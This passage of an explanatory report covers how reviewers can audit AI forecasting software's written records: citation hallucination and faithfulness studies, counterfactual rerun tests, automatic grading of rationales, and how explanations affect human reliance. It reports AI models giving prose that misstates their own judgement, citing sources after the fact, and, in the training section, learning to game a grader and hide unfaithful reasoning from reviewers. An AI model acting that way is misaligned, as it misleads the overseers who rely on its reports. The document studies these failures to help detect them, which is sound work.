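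GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98 per cent of the questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8 per cent of its ordinary answers. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but then described earlier work as having covered most of it. The gap between judgements and plain statements was between 30 and 90 percentage points for all six systems, and across 22 models it tended to be larger in the more capable ones. Some of this hedging may be fair, since a new question can overlap with old work, but someone who read only the prose would have a poor idea of the model's judgement.

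Zyskind also tried to close the gap. When all six systems received the same papers, 52 per cent of their ordinary answers stated plainly that the question was open. Instructing the models to begin with their judgement raised this only to 63 per cent, because later paragraphs blurred the judgement again. The figure rose to 92 per cent with a fixed template that inserted the separate judgement, followed by the model's separate checks of the cited papers. Forecasting software could fill in its record the same way, from items it saved while producing the forecast, instead of prompting a model for an explanation at the end.

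### Whether the cited source exists and supports the claim

Checking a citation means asking whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the forecast depended on it. Software can check the first with almost no human help. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems from 2025 or earlier. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had no copy of it.

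By this measure, between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses were invented, although some may have been real pages that nobody archived. The rate was 10.7 per cent for deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, and 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary search. The rate for deep research agents mostly reflects one Google agent, at 13.3 per cent; OpenAI's agent was at 3.5 per cent. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing addresses, the share that did not work fell below 1 per cent.

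A working link is weak evidence that the claim that cites it is right. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions and had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the claims.

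As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been intended to cover. This may overstate the share of unsupported claims, but it is less likely to explain why the share of supported claims fell as the limit rose.

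"Unsupported" also covers faults that vary widely in seriousness. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that of 4,649 citations to real sources, 37 per cent fully supported the claim, 47 per cent partly supported it and 16 per cent did not support it. In papers written by AI research agents, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found 53 numbers without proper support, of which 47 were real values attached to the wrong thing. Some were standard deviations reported as means, and others were results for a different model. A reviewer who finds "4.2 metres" in the source also has to check that the figure comes from the gauge at the town bridge.

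Some stages of an automated research system introduce more errors than others. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences back through three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. Citations supported 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed them in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of short extracts from single documents were faulty, compared with 70.8 per cent of notes that combined several documents.

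Most of the faults in AI-Q's final reports arose in the last stage, when one agent assembled the text. About 30 per cent of that agent's errors were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In a larger test, giving the agent the extracts instead of the notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent, but this gain could be due to chance. An extract beside each claim is still more useful to a reviewer than a note.

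These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the checking, so they can't be compared with one another. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same answers. The share of citations that the checkers called unsupported ranged from about 3 to about 18 per cent. On claims that people had labelled, the most lenient checker accepted 90 per cent of the supported claims but caught only 54 per cent of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97 per cent of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25 per cent of the supported ones.

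Goo and colleagues propose calibrating a checker on citations that people have already judged to be unsupported. The checker gives each of these n citations a score for how well the source supports the claim. The agency sorts the scores from lowest to highest and chooses α, the share of bad citations it can tolerate missing. It then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the one in position k, where:

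k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, k is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among the old scores, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the first 90. This guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the old ones. It also doesn't limit how many sound citations the checker flags, which someone must read as well.

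A safeguard that takes less work is to have the model check its citations one at a time. In Zyskind's test on newly accepted papers, the models' answers described a cited paper as nearly or fully answering the question 43 times, and 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the same models checked each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions.

### Whether the forecast depended on the source

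A source can support a claim without having contributed to it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite any document that agrees. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were added after the fact in this way.

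Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with smaller models. In one case, a model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers copied four words of that answer into an unrelated plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

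The basic model moved its citation to the doctored passage for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 per cent on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three versions with further training in searching and answering did no better overall. The models have only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

The experiment also shows why an edited run should be compared with an unedited one. In one variant, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The basic model cited that passage every time without the planted words, and 79 to 90 per cent of the time with them, depending on the set of questions. Without the unedited run, a reader could mistake the second figure for a large effect of the planted words.

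### Sources that are wrong

A citation can pass all three checks and still mislead if the source is unreliable. Curveball's reports existed, they described mobile plants, and the October 2002 estimate depended on them. A faithful record would have shown that dependence, but his reports would still have been unreliable. The record therefore also needs the kind of note on source quality that analysts should write under ICD 203.

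*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that a rationale can note that reports conflict without the conflict affecting the forecast number. If a source looks doubtful, the reviewer therefore has to find out how much the number depends on it, even when the rationale already expresses doubt.

### Tests for a reviewer with access to the software

A reviewer who can rerun the software can run three useful tests: removing an item of evidence, reversing an assumption, and giving the record alone to a fresh forecaster. Each test should use the stored evidence, with web search switched off. Otherwise the software may find the removed item again, or find something new that changes the forecast.

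Each version also needs several runs, as in the software's own test of assumptions. If s is the standard deviation of single runs, and the reviewer makes n runs of each version, then the difference between the two averages has a standard error of:

s × √(2/n)

A difference between the two versions is unlikely to be chance if it is more than about twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and ten runs of each version, the standard error is 0.045, so the reviewer can take differences above 0.09 seriously. On the WorldAtlas question, where Murphy's runs had a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting a difference of 0.10 would take 32 runs of each version. Someone who tests twenty items will probably see one apparent effect by chance, so a surprising result is worth checking with a fresh set of runs.

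Suppose the agency's reviewer gets the following results for the forecast of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Version, ten runs each | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Everything the software received | 0.70 |
| Soil readings removed | 0.68 |
| Remark about the director removed | 0.41 |
| Added statement that the dam's gates will stay shut | 0.71 |
| Added statement that the dam's gates will open on Saturday | 0.84 |
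| Another model, given only the question | 0.30 |
| Another model, given the question and the record without its probability | 0.43 |

**Removing an item.** Taking out the remark about the director lowers the forecast by 0.29, far more than chance would explain. Taking out the soil readings lowers it by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The software may still have taken the soil into account, because another item, such as a report of waterlogged fields, may have carried the same information. The copied bulletin in the argument graph is a similar case.

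The model may also have learned the removed evidence in training. Zyskind replaced the paper closest to each research question with one that shared only its topic. This reduced hedged answers by 47 percentage points when the model had not learned the missing paper in training, but by only 14 when it had. Training can't have included Wednesday's gauge reading, but it may well have covered a famous flood in the same town.

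One advantage of replacing an item in this way, rather than deleting it, is that the amount of material stays the same. The reviewer should also compare both the numbers and the text, because the text can change much more than the judgement behind it. In Zyskind's results across the six systems, the replacement cut the share of hedged answers from 61 to 33 per cent, while the share of questions that the models separately classified as open fell only from 97 to 91 per cent.

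A reviewer can reverse an assumption to test whether the forecast changes as the record implies. The agency's software already does this to decide which assumptions belong in the record. If the record lists the shut gates as a reason for a lower forecast, replacing that assumption with a statement that the gates will open should raise the forecast.

The right comparison is between 0.84 and 0.71, because both of those runs contain an added sentence about the gates and the 0.70 run does not. Models can react to a statement simply because someone added it, as the planted hints show. A reviewer can also check for this by reversing something irrelevant, such as whether the road stays open. If that also raises the forecast by 0.13, the software is responding to the intervention itself.

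A related test alters the reasoning instead of the evidence. Young reports that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut short the chains of thought of Claude models, or inserted mistakes into them, to see whether the answers changed. How much the answers changed varied considerably from task to task. Finding that a program's record is faithful for one kind of question therefore doesn't show that its records are faithful for another.

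**Giving the record to a fresh forecaster.** The reviewer removes the probability from the record, along with phrases such as "very likely", and gives the rest to a model that has seen nothing else. If the written reasons justify 0.70, the new forecast should be close to that. Unlike the other two tests, this one can reveal an influence that nobody suspected, because the reviewer does not have to guess what might have influenced the forecast.

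In the table, the second model forecasts 0.43 with the record's reasons and 0.30 without them. The reasons therefore have some effect, but something outside the record must account for the rest of the gap between 0.30 and the original forecast. It could be the director, or the second model may just be more cautious. Running the record through a fresh session of the original model would help distinguish these explanations.

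Agreement between the two forecasts is harder to interpret than a gap. If the second model would have forecast 0.70 from the question alone, its agreement with the record is not evidence about the reasons. Two models with similar training may also fill in a missing step in an argument with the same unstated belief. And a record can pass this test while being unfaithful, if the software reached 0.70 for one reason and then found others that justify the same number.

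### When an unfaithful record is still useful

One could reply that none of this matters if the argument in the record is good. A proof is no worse if the mathematician first guessed the theorem from a dream. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue similarly about monitoring AI systems that a chain of thought can be highly informative even when it doesn't mirror the computation behind the answer. A reviewer might learn from the agency's record that the soil is saturated and the reservoir is full, which is useful to know whatever led the software to forecast 0.70.

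The reply works when the reviewer can derive a probability from the stated evidence without relying on the software's number. In the earlier calculation, the storm archive and three likelihood ratios led to 0.375, and an engineer could check each step. This is easier when the software calculates its forecast from odds or an argument graph, although an unstated influence can still affect the starting numbers. Few forecasts are as self-contained as a proof, and they become less so as more steps depend on judgement.

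The evidence must also be a fair selection. Software that has already predicted a flood can leave out the facts that point against one, even if every fact it lists is true and correctly cited. Checking the listed facts won't reveal the missing ones. An argument that looks sound but is based on such a selection may be worse than no argument, unless the reviewer independently looks for contrary evidence.

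If the software has a good Brier score over hundreds of past questions, that score measures the accuracy of the process that produced 0.70, including anything the record left out. A reviewer who recalculates from the stated reasons has made a new forecast, and the old score doesn't show how accurate it is. The agency can rely on the software's track record or on the written argument, but the track record supports the argument only if the argument faithfully describes how the software produced its forecasts.

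Faithfulness matters most when the agency intends to start from the software's number and correct it. An objection to a stated reason should then change the forecast by about as much as that reason contributed, and the reviewer can't know how much that was if the reason was added after the forecast was made. Faithfulness also matters for later forecasts. A reviewer who rebuilds this one from the archive may reach a good decision about the tents, but the software will still distort its forecast for a different town in the same way when the next officer mentions the director's opinion.

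## How the quality of written reasoning is graded

A reviewer who can't rerun the software has only the text to go by, and may trust a forecast more because its reasoning looks good. Researchers can test whether that trust is justified by collecting many forecasts with written rationales, grading the rationales, and comparing the grades with the forecasts' accuracy.

### Why one outcome cannot grade one rationale

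Suppose a record puts the chance of a flood at 0.3, and this is the best possible forecast from the available evidence. The town will still flood three times in ten, and each time the reasoning will look wrong. If p is the true chance and f is the forecast, the Brier score will on average be:

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from chance, and no forecaster can remove it. The second part is the penalty for a bad forecast. When p is 0.3, a sound forecast of 0.3 scores 0.21 on average and a mistaken forecast of 0.4 scores 0.22. But if the town floods, the mistaken forecast gets the better score (0.36 against 0.49).

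It takes many questions to separate the two. The mistaken forecast scores better by 0.13 when there is a flood and worse by 0.07 when there isn't, so the gap averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.092. For the average gap to be twice its standard error, the number of independent questions has to be about:

n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

Larger errors can be detected over fewer questions. When the true chance is 0.3, a forecaster who says 0.7 still scores better than one who says 0.3 on three questions in ten, but has less than a 3 per cent chance of the better average score over 21 questions.

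Marking forecasts as right or wrong discards even more information, because forecasts of 0.3 and 0.01 both count as "no". Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, criticise other tests of language models for using this measure. Their test, Prophet Arena, covers 1,367 events from live prediction markets. Every model receives the same news sources and market prices, then gives probabilities with a short rationale. The researchers store the rationales but calculate the forecasting scores from the probabilities alone.

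Pooling thousands of rationales by different writers reduces this noise. It can show which features of the writing tend to accompany accurate forecasts, but not whether any one rationale was sound.

### Sixty patterns in tournament rationales

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. Most of their data comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015. They kept the first rationale each person wrote on each yes-or-no question, if it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions, with a median length of 35 words.

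The team listed sixty patterns from research on judgement, such as using past cases or relying on gut feeling, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. GPT-4o received the question, the forecast and the rationale, and scored each pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A statistical method then combined the scores into one number, giving weight to the patterns that best predicted accuracy and dropping many of the others. The team fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

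Because some questions are harder than others, the study compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of up to 11 forecasts made just before it. The pattern score had a correlation of 0.19 with this measure, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Squaring 0.19 gives the share of the variation in accuracy between single forecasts that the score accounts for, about 4 per cent. For forecasters with at least ten qualifying questions in a season, the correlation with their average accuracy was higher, at 0.51 (about 26 per cent of the variation), because averaging removes much of the luck.

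In a separate test, the team fitted the weights on one season and applied them to the next. The table gives average correlations with accuracy in the later season.

| Predictor | Single forecasts | Forecasters' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Forecaster's accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Older text-analysis software | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

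A track record is therefore the better guide to a forecaster, but the pattern score is useful when there isn't one.

The pattern score was much better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. When Karvetski and colleagues divided the forecasts into nine equal groups by pattern score, the lowest group was worse than the crowd by an average of 0.13 on the Brier score, and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Above that, accuracy hardly improved. Keeping only the highest-scoring forecasts also did little to improve the group's median forecast. Software that drafts ten forecasts should therefore not publish one just because it has the best-written rationale.

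### Patterns that went with accuracy

Most of the patterns related to accuracy in the direction that the researchers had predicted. These were among the clearest:

| Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|
| The text and the number agree about what is likely and how uncertain it is | The text and the number disagree |
| Mostly facts that a reader could verify | Mostly vague or emotive generalities |
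| Concrete detail about how events would unfold | A complex situation reduced to a simple one |
| Attention to the time left before the deadline | Gut feeling without evidence |
| Agreement with a point made by a teammate | Evidence for only one favoured outcome |
| | A claim that the event certainly will or won't happen |
| | Attention to the current case only, ignoring past ones |

Analytical patterns such as base rates, analogies and alternative scenarios were generally associated with higher accuracy, and none was associated with lower accuracy. They were also less common than causal reasoning, which appeared in 77 per cent of rationales, while statistical reasoning appeared in 19 per cent.

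The weights on individual patterns need careful interpretation. "Extreme confidence" had a large negative weight for single forecasts, but "inevitable or impossible", which describes much the same language, had a positive one. Forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast tended to be slightly better, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

None of this shows that adopting a pattern improves a forecast. More careful people may both cite more facts and forecast better, in which case adding facts to a careless forecast would not help.

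Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the tournament forecasters' rationales. These included several features that a forecast record is supposed to have, such as assessing a source's credibility, testing how sensitive a statistical estimate is, stating confidence in each step of an argument, and breaking the question into parts. With so few examples, we can't tell from the study whether writing these things down is associated with accuracy.

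### What human raters rewarded

During the tournament's last season, forecasters on a parallel platform rated selected rationales from one to five for usefulness, using a checklist from their training. The researchers analysed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score.

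The raters generally favoured the right patterns but weighted them wrongly. Their ratings correlated with the use of verifiable facts (0.64) and with length, measured as the square root of the word count (0.62), but length had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). When the researchers considered all the patterns together, extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast, yet it barely affected the ratings.

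The raters did not see the probabilities that GPT-4o was given, so they could not judge whether a rationale matched its probability. That match had the largest positive weight in the pattern score, so some of the software's advantage may come from having more information.

People did better in a second dataset, from a 2025 study of team forecasting in which participants rated how helpful they found each other's rationales. For single forecasts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, compared with 0.16 for the pattern score, which still used the weights from the old tournament. For forecasters' averages, the pattern score had the higher correlation, at 0.46 compared with 0.33 for the ratings. In this dataset, length was the feature most closely related to the human ratings, ahead of the use of verifiable facts.

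An older study seems to suggest that longer rationales are better. In *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts*, Kotamraju and Blanco (2021) read 200 justifications for wrong predictions and 200 for correct ones from a public forecasting site. Justifications shorter than about 20 words made up 78 per cent of those for wrong predictions and 65 per cent of those for correct ones. Justifications without a logical argument made up 62.5 per cent and 47.5 per cent, respectively.

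Both findings can be true if a rationale of a few words is too short to contain an argument but extra paragraphs add little. The later study left out rationales under ten words, many of which were stock phrases. Kotamraju and Blanco also sampled from days when their own software had got the question wrong, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary forecasts.

Raters also often disagreed with one another. In the tournament, pairs of raters who had read at least 100 of the same rationales had an average kappa of 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The rating a rationale receives may therefore depend a good deal on who reviews it.

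### Whether raters can apply ICD 203 consistently

A written standard might make raters more consistent. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested this in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, using a slightly adapted version of the rating scale that ODNI staff use to apply ICD 203. In their first experiment, 41 postgraduate students with no knowledge of the scale graded 27 reports, with three students grading each one. The reports were answers to six self-contained reasoning problems, and the students rated them from poor to excellent on eight criteria. In a second experiment, the raters received basic training first.

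The researchers conclude that ratings based on the standards are at least fairly reliable, and that even novices' ratings correlate at least moderately with those of experts. Training improved both the reliability and the correlation. Weighting the eight criteria equally gave noticeably different results from weighting evidence and reasoning more heavily than communication, so an agency that adopts the standards should also specify how raters combine the eight grades into one.

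It is less certain that the raters could pick out correct reasoning. The experts belonged to the research project building the platform on which the reports were written, and they had tested it by writing such reports themselves. Marcoci and colleagues treated the experts' average rating of each report as close to its true quality. The experiment shows that novices can partly reproduce these experts' judgement, which may or may not be right.

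The study did not test whether highly rated reports reach more accurate conclusions. The researchers quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who say that US intelligence has made "a massive institutional bet" that they do. The tournament results modestly support that bet, since some patterns in ICD 203, such as sound argument and well-expressed uncertainty, resemble patterns associated with accuracy.

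### Comparing the reasons with what happened

Once the outcome is known, a researcher can check whether the rationale identified what led to it, instead of grading how the reasoning reads. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) does this with 345 questions that had already resolved. Each language model forecasts from a simulated date in the past and can search only for articles published before that date. It submits an answer, a probability and its sources, and in some versions of the test also a graph of the events it expects to matter.

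A second system, which can read everything published up to the resolution date, then builds a graph of the events that led to the outcome. The test uses this graph to grade the forecast in two ways:

- Source precision is the share of the model's sources that also appear among the articles behind the hindsight graph.
- Key-event recall is the share of the five most important events in the hindsight graph that the model's graph contains. An event counts only if the wording is similar and the dates are within seven days.

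The table gives average results for the version with both search and a graph, across six models.

| Forecast | Number | Key-event recall | Source precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 338 | 10.8% | 62.6% |
| Incorrect | 187 | 8.0% | 48.0% |

Correct forecasts had more relevant sources, but they identified barely more of the key events than incorrect ones. Chi and colleagues do not count how many correct forecasts had bad reasons, and the low recall figures can't replace that count because a model might describe a key event in different words. A looser comparison raised average recall from 9.8 to 14.2 per cent. Some key events may also have happened after the forecast. If a dam operator decides on Saturday to open the gates, a record written on Wednesday can be sound without predicting that decision.

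The hindsight graphs also contain errors. Human annotators checked 492 events from the graphs and accepted 68 per cent. They rejected 23 per cent as invented, wrongly dated or unsupported by the source, and could not decide on the rest.

The clearest sign in this test that a model was right for the wrong reason is GPT-5.4's higher score on older questions. Without any search, it answered 69 per cent of 120 questions correctly. It got 53 per cent on the 55 that opened after its training data ended, which implies about 83 per cent on the 65 older ones. Some of the older questions may have been easier, but a gap this large suggests that the model recalled many of the answers from its training data, and a rationale written to accompany a recalled answer could still look excellent.

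Asking for better-documented reasoning did not make the forecasts more accurate. Models that could search were right 68.8 per cent of the time without drawing a graph and 64.4 per cent with one. Chi and colleagues suggest that models can identify relevant events but weigh them badly when choosing an answer.

### Language models as graders

Grading thousands of rationales by hand is slow, while GPT-4o scored the whole tournament sample for about $400. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, they also agreed more closely than the human raters did, with a kappa of 0.59 compared with 0.24. The models had an easier task, though, because they looked for defined patterns while the people judged overall usefulness. The two models could also agree because they share a bias.

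A grading model's training data may include the outcome of the event. The tournament ended in 2015, well before GPT-4o's training data did, so the model could have given higher scores to rationales that pointed to the right answer. Karvetski and colleagues addressed this with the 2025 dataset, whose questions resolved after the training data ended. The correlation with accuracy fell only slightly for single forecasts, from 0.19 to 0.16, so memorized outcomes probably explain little of the result. A grader that can search the web could still find the outcome, so the agency should keep search off when it grades old forecasts.

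The prompt also affects the scores. When the researchers reworded it in six ways, 82 to 95 per cent of GPT-4o's scores stayed the same. When they had the model score one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only 60 per cent did. Grades are therefore comparable only if they come from the same model and the same prompt.

A grader might also give higher grades to long or polished text, or to text that resembles its own writing. The agency can test for this by changing a record without changing its reasoning. It could repeat some of the evidence in different words, or have another model rewrite the record in a plainer style, and then grade each version several times. If the padded version consistently gets a higher grade, the extra length is raising the grade.

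The tournament score is also based on rationales written by people, and it was useful mainly for identifying the worst of them, many of which relied on gut feeling or vague generalities. Current language models can easily produce specific, well-organised prose for a bad forecast, so these warning signs may be rarer in their records. An agency would need to test the score on its own software's past forecasts before relying on it.

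### Training writers towards the score

Developers may use an automatic grader to train the software that writes the records. Suppose the agency's software forecasts a 0.70 chance of a flood, writes ten rationales for that number, and keeps the one with the highest grade. All ten versions give the same forecast and will get the same Brier score, so the higher grade reflects only a difference in the writing.

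Training repeats this selection many times and adjusts the model to write more like the selected rationales. If the grader shares the tournament raters' preferences, the model will learn to write longer rationales with more facts. If the grader uses the pattern score, the model can learn to mention the deadline and avoid words such as "certainly". It can make these changes after choosing its forecast. The grade will then rise without any gain in accuracy, and a low grade will no longer be a sign of a weak forecast.

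Training can also hide evidence that a record is unfaithful. In the earlier example, a remark about the regional director raised the forecast to 0.70, although the stated reasons supported only about 0.43. A careful grader might notice this mismatch, which would lead a reviewer to ask what else had influenced the forecast. But a model that gets higher grades when its text and number agree could learn to make the stated reasons sound stronger. The reviewer would then see no mismatch, even though the remark still influenced the forecast.

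Teaching the underlying skill is different from rewarding its appearance. Karvetski and colleagues found that tournament forecasters randomly assigned to probability training wrote rationales with more statistical reasoning and more facts. Such training could improve both the forecasts and the writing, but a rise in the pattern score alone would not show that both had improved.

Developers can reduce the problem by training the forecasting model on Brier scores and keeping at least one grader out of training. After each round of training, they should also check on new questions whether that grader's scores still predict accuracy. By the earlier calculation, detecting a small change could take hundreds of resolved forecasts, so the scores may become less predictive long before this check can show it.

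## What explanations do to the people who read them

Grading a rationale can reveal something about the forecast, but not how the rationale affects its readers. Reviewers need explanations that help them spot wrong forecasts. An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept every forecast, right or wrong, can still seem helpful. To tell these effects apart, several teams have shown people right and wrong answers from an AI system, with and without explanations.

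### Accuracy, reliance and recovery

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the person's final answer is right. Reliance is how often the person follows the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Recovery is how often the person gives the right answer when the AI's answer is wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, then:

accuracy = a × (agreement when the AI is right) + (1 − a) × (recovery when the AI is wrong)

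Suppose the relief agency's software gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time. An officer who accepts everything scores 0.75. A reviewer who accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones scores:

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70

The reviewer is less accurate than the officer overall, but catches errors the officer never would. If the agency examines each objection before changing a forecast, a false alarm takes time but doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Recovery is therefore the measure closest to the reviewer's job. An explanation that raises accuracy only by increasing agreement doesn't help the reviewer catch errors.

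### More reliance without more accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked each of 320 online participants to predict from a short table of facts either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

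Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four groups, although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 44 per cent of the time. Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The evidence for an increase was weaker with the persuasive style, and reliance declined with the extremely persuasive one, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

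In an analysis it had not planned in advance, the team compared reliance on the AI's right and wrong predictions. Reliance on the wrong ones had risen as much as reliance on the right ones, and in some cases more. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which should have helped them judge how far to trust the AI. A reviewer who examines a forecast before the event doesn't get this feedback.

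### Explanations that helped with logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a very different result with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. Eighty university students, in four groups of 20, answered ten four-option questions. ChatGPT-5 answered six of the ten correctly.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Accuracy |
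|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the 60 per cent that anyone could have scored by copying the AI. This group scored 24 percentage points higher than the group with no explanation. According to the formula, 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. The explanations therefore helped participants find errors, although participants still left more than half of them uncorrected.

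The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

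In a second experiment with 100 students, those who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance.

### Whether a reader can check the answer

The contrast between the LSAT questions and the income and course predictions likely arises because readers can check a logical step on the page. Suppose a question includes the premise that everyone who finished a course passed the exam, and the explanation is that Anna must have finished the course because she passed. A careful reader can see that this does not follow, because people who dropped out might have passed too. But suppose a student is predicted to pass, and the explanation is that she studies five to ten hours a week. The reader can confirm the hours in the table but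 not that they are enough.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. In their maze example, a person told only that a route exists has to trust the AI system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 published results. In five, the explanations allowed readers to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did better when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to judging a single answer, though they accept that faithful explanations may help find faults in the system.

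The income and course predictions fit Fok and Weld's argument, but the LSAT results fit it only partly. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and Fok and Weld had classified the explanations in that experiment as not allowing verification. The argument therefore accounts for the modest result for expert explanations, but it gives no reason to expect ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same kind of question to work so much better.

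Those explanations may have been easier to check. ChatGPT-5 had instructions to write a sentence or two about each of the four options, so readers could apparently compare the alternatives. Students also rated them clearer than the experts' explanations. But Fok and Weld classified studies whose results they could already see. Unless someone can judge, before running the experiment, how easy an explanation is to check, the argument can be made to fit almost any result. Cohen and colleagues also caution that they can't isolate the cause, because their logic and puzzle experiments differed in several ways, including the model and the type of explanation.

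The puzzles suggest that the effort of checking also matters. A reader can in principle compare a stated rule with the picture, but must first turn the words into shapes. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree that depends on the reader, the task and the explanation.

A reviewer can't verify on Wednesday that a town will flood on Sunday, but can check parts of the record, such as the gauge reading, the number of past floods in the archive and the multiplication of the odds. These checks can reveal mistakes, but a record that passes all of them can still contain a bad judgement, such as the ratio of 1.5 for the rain forecast. Finding a mistake doesn't prove that the town will stay dry, because other arguments for a flood may remain. The reviewer should recalculate the forecast without the bad step.

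### Sources and contradictions

Sources give readers another way to check an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 online participants eight difficult yes-or-no factual questions. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of these answers were right. Some answers had an explanation, some had three links to sources, some had both and some had neither.

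| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources raised the recovery rate (last column) and explanations lowered it. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit. With these figures, sources alone give the best overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, and sources with an explanation give the best accuracy above that. For a reviewer whose job is to find errors, sources alone are better in either case.

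Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the AI's answer was wrong and had no sources, participants wanted to ask one 65 per cent of the time without an explanation, but only 28 per cent of the time with one. This effect is bad for reviewers, who should be asking what the record leaves out.

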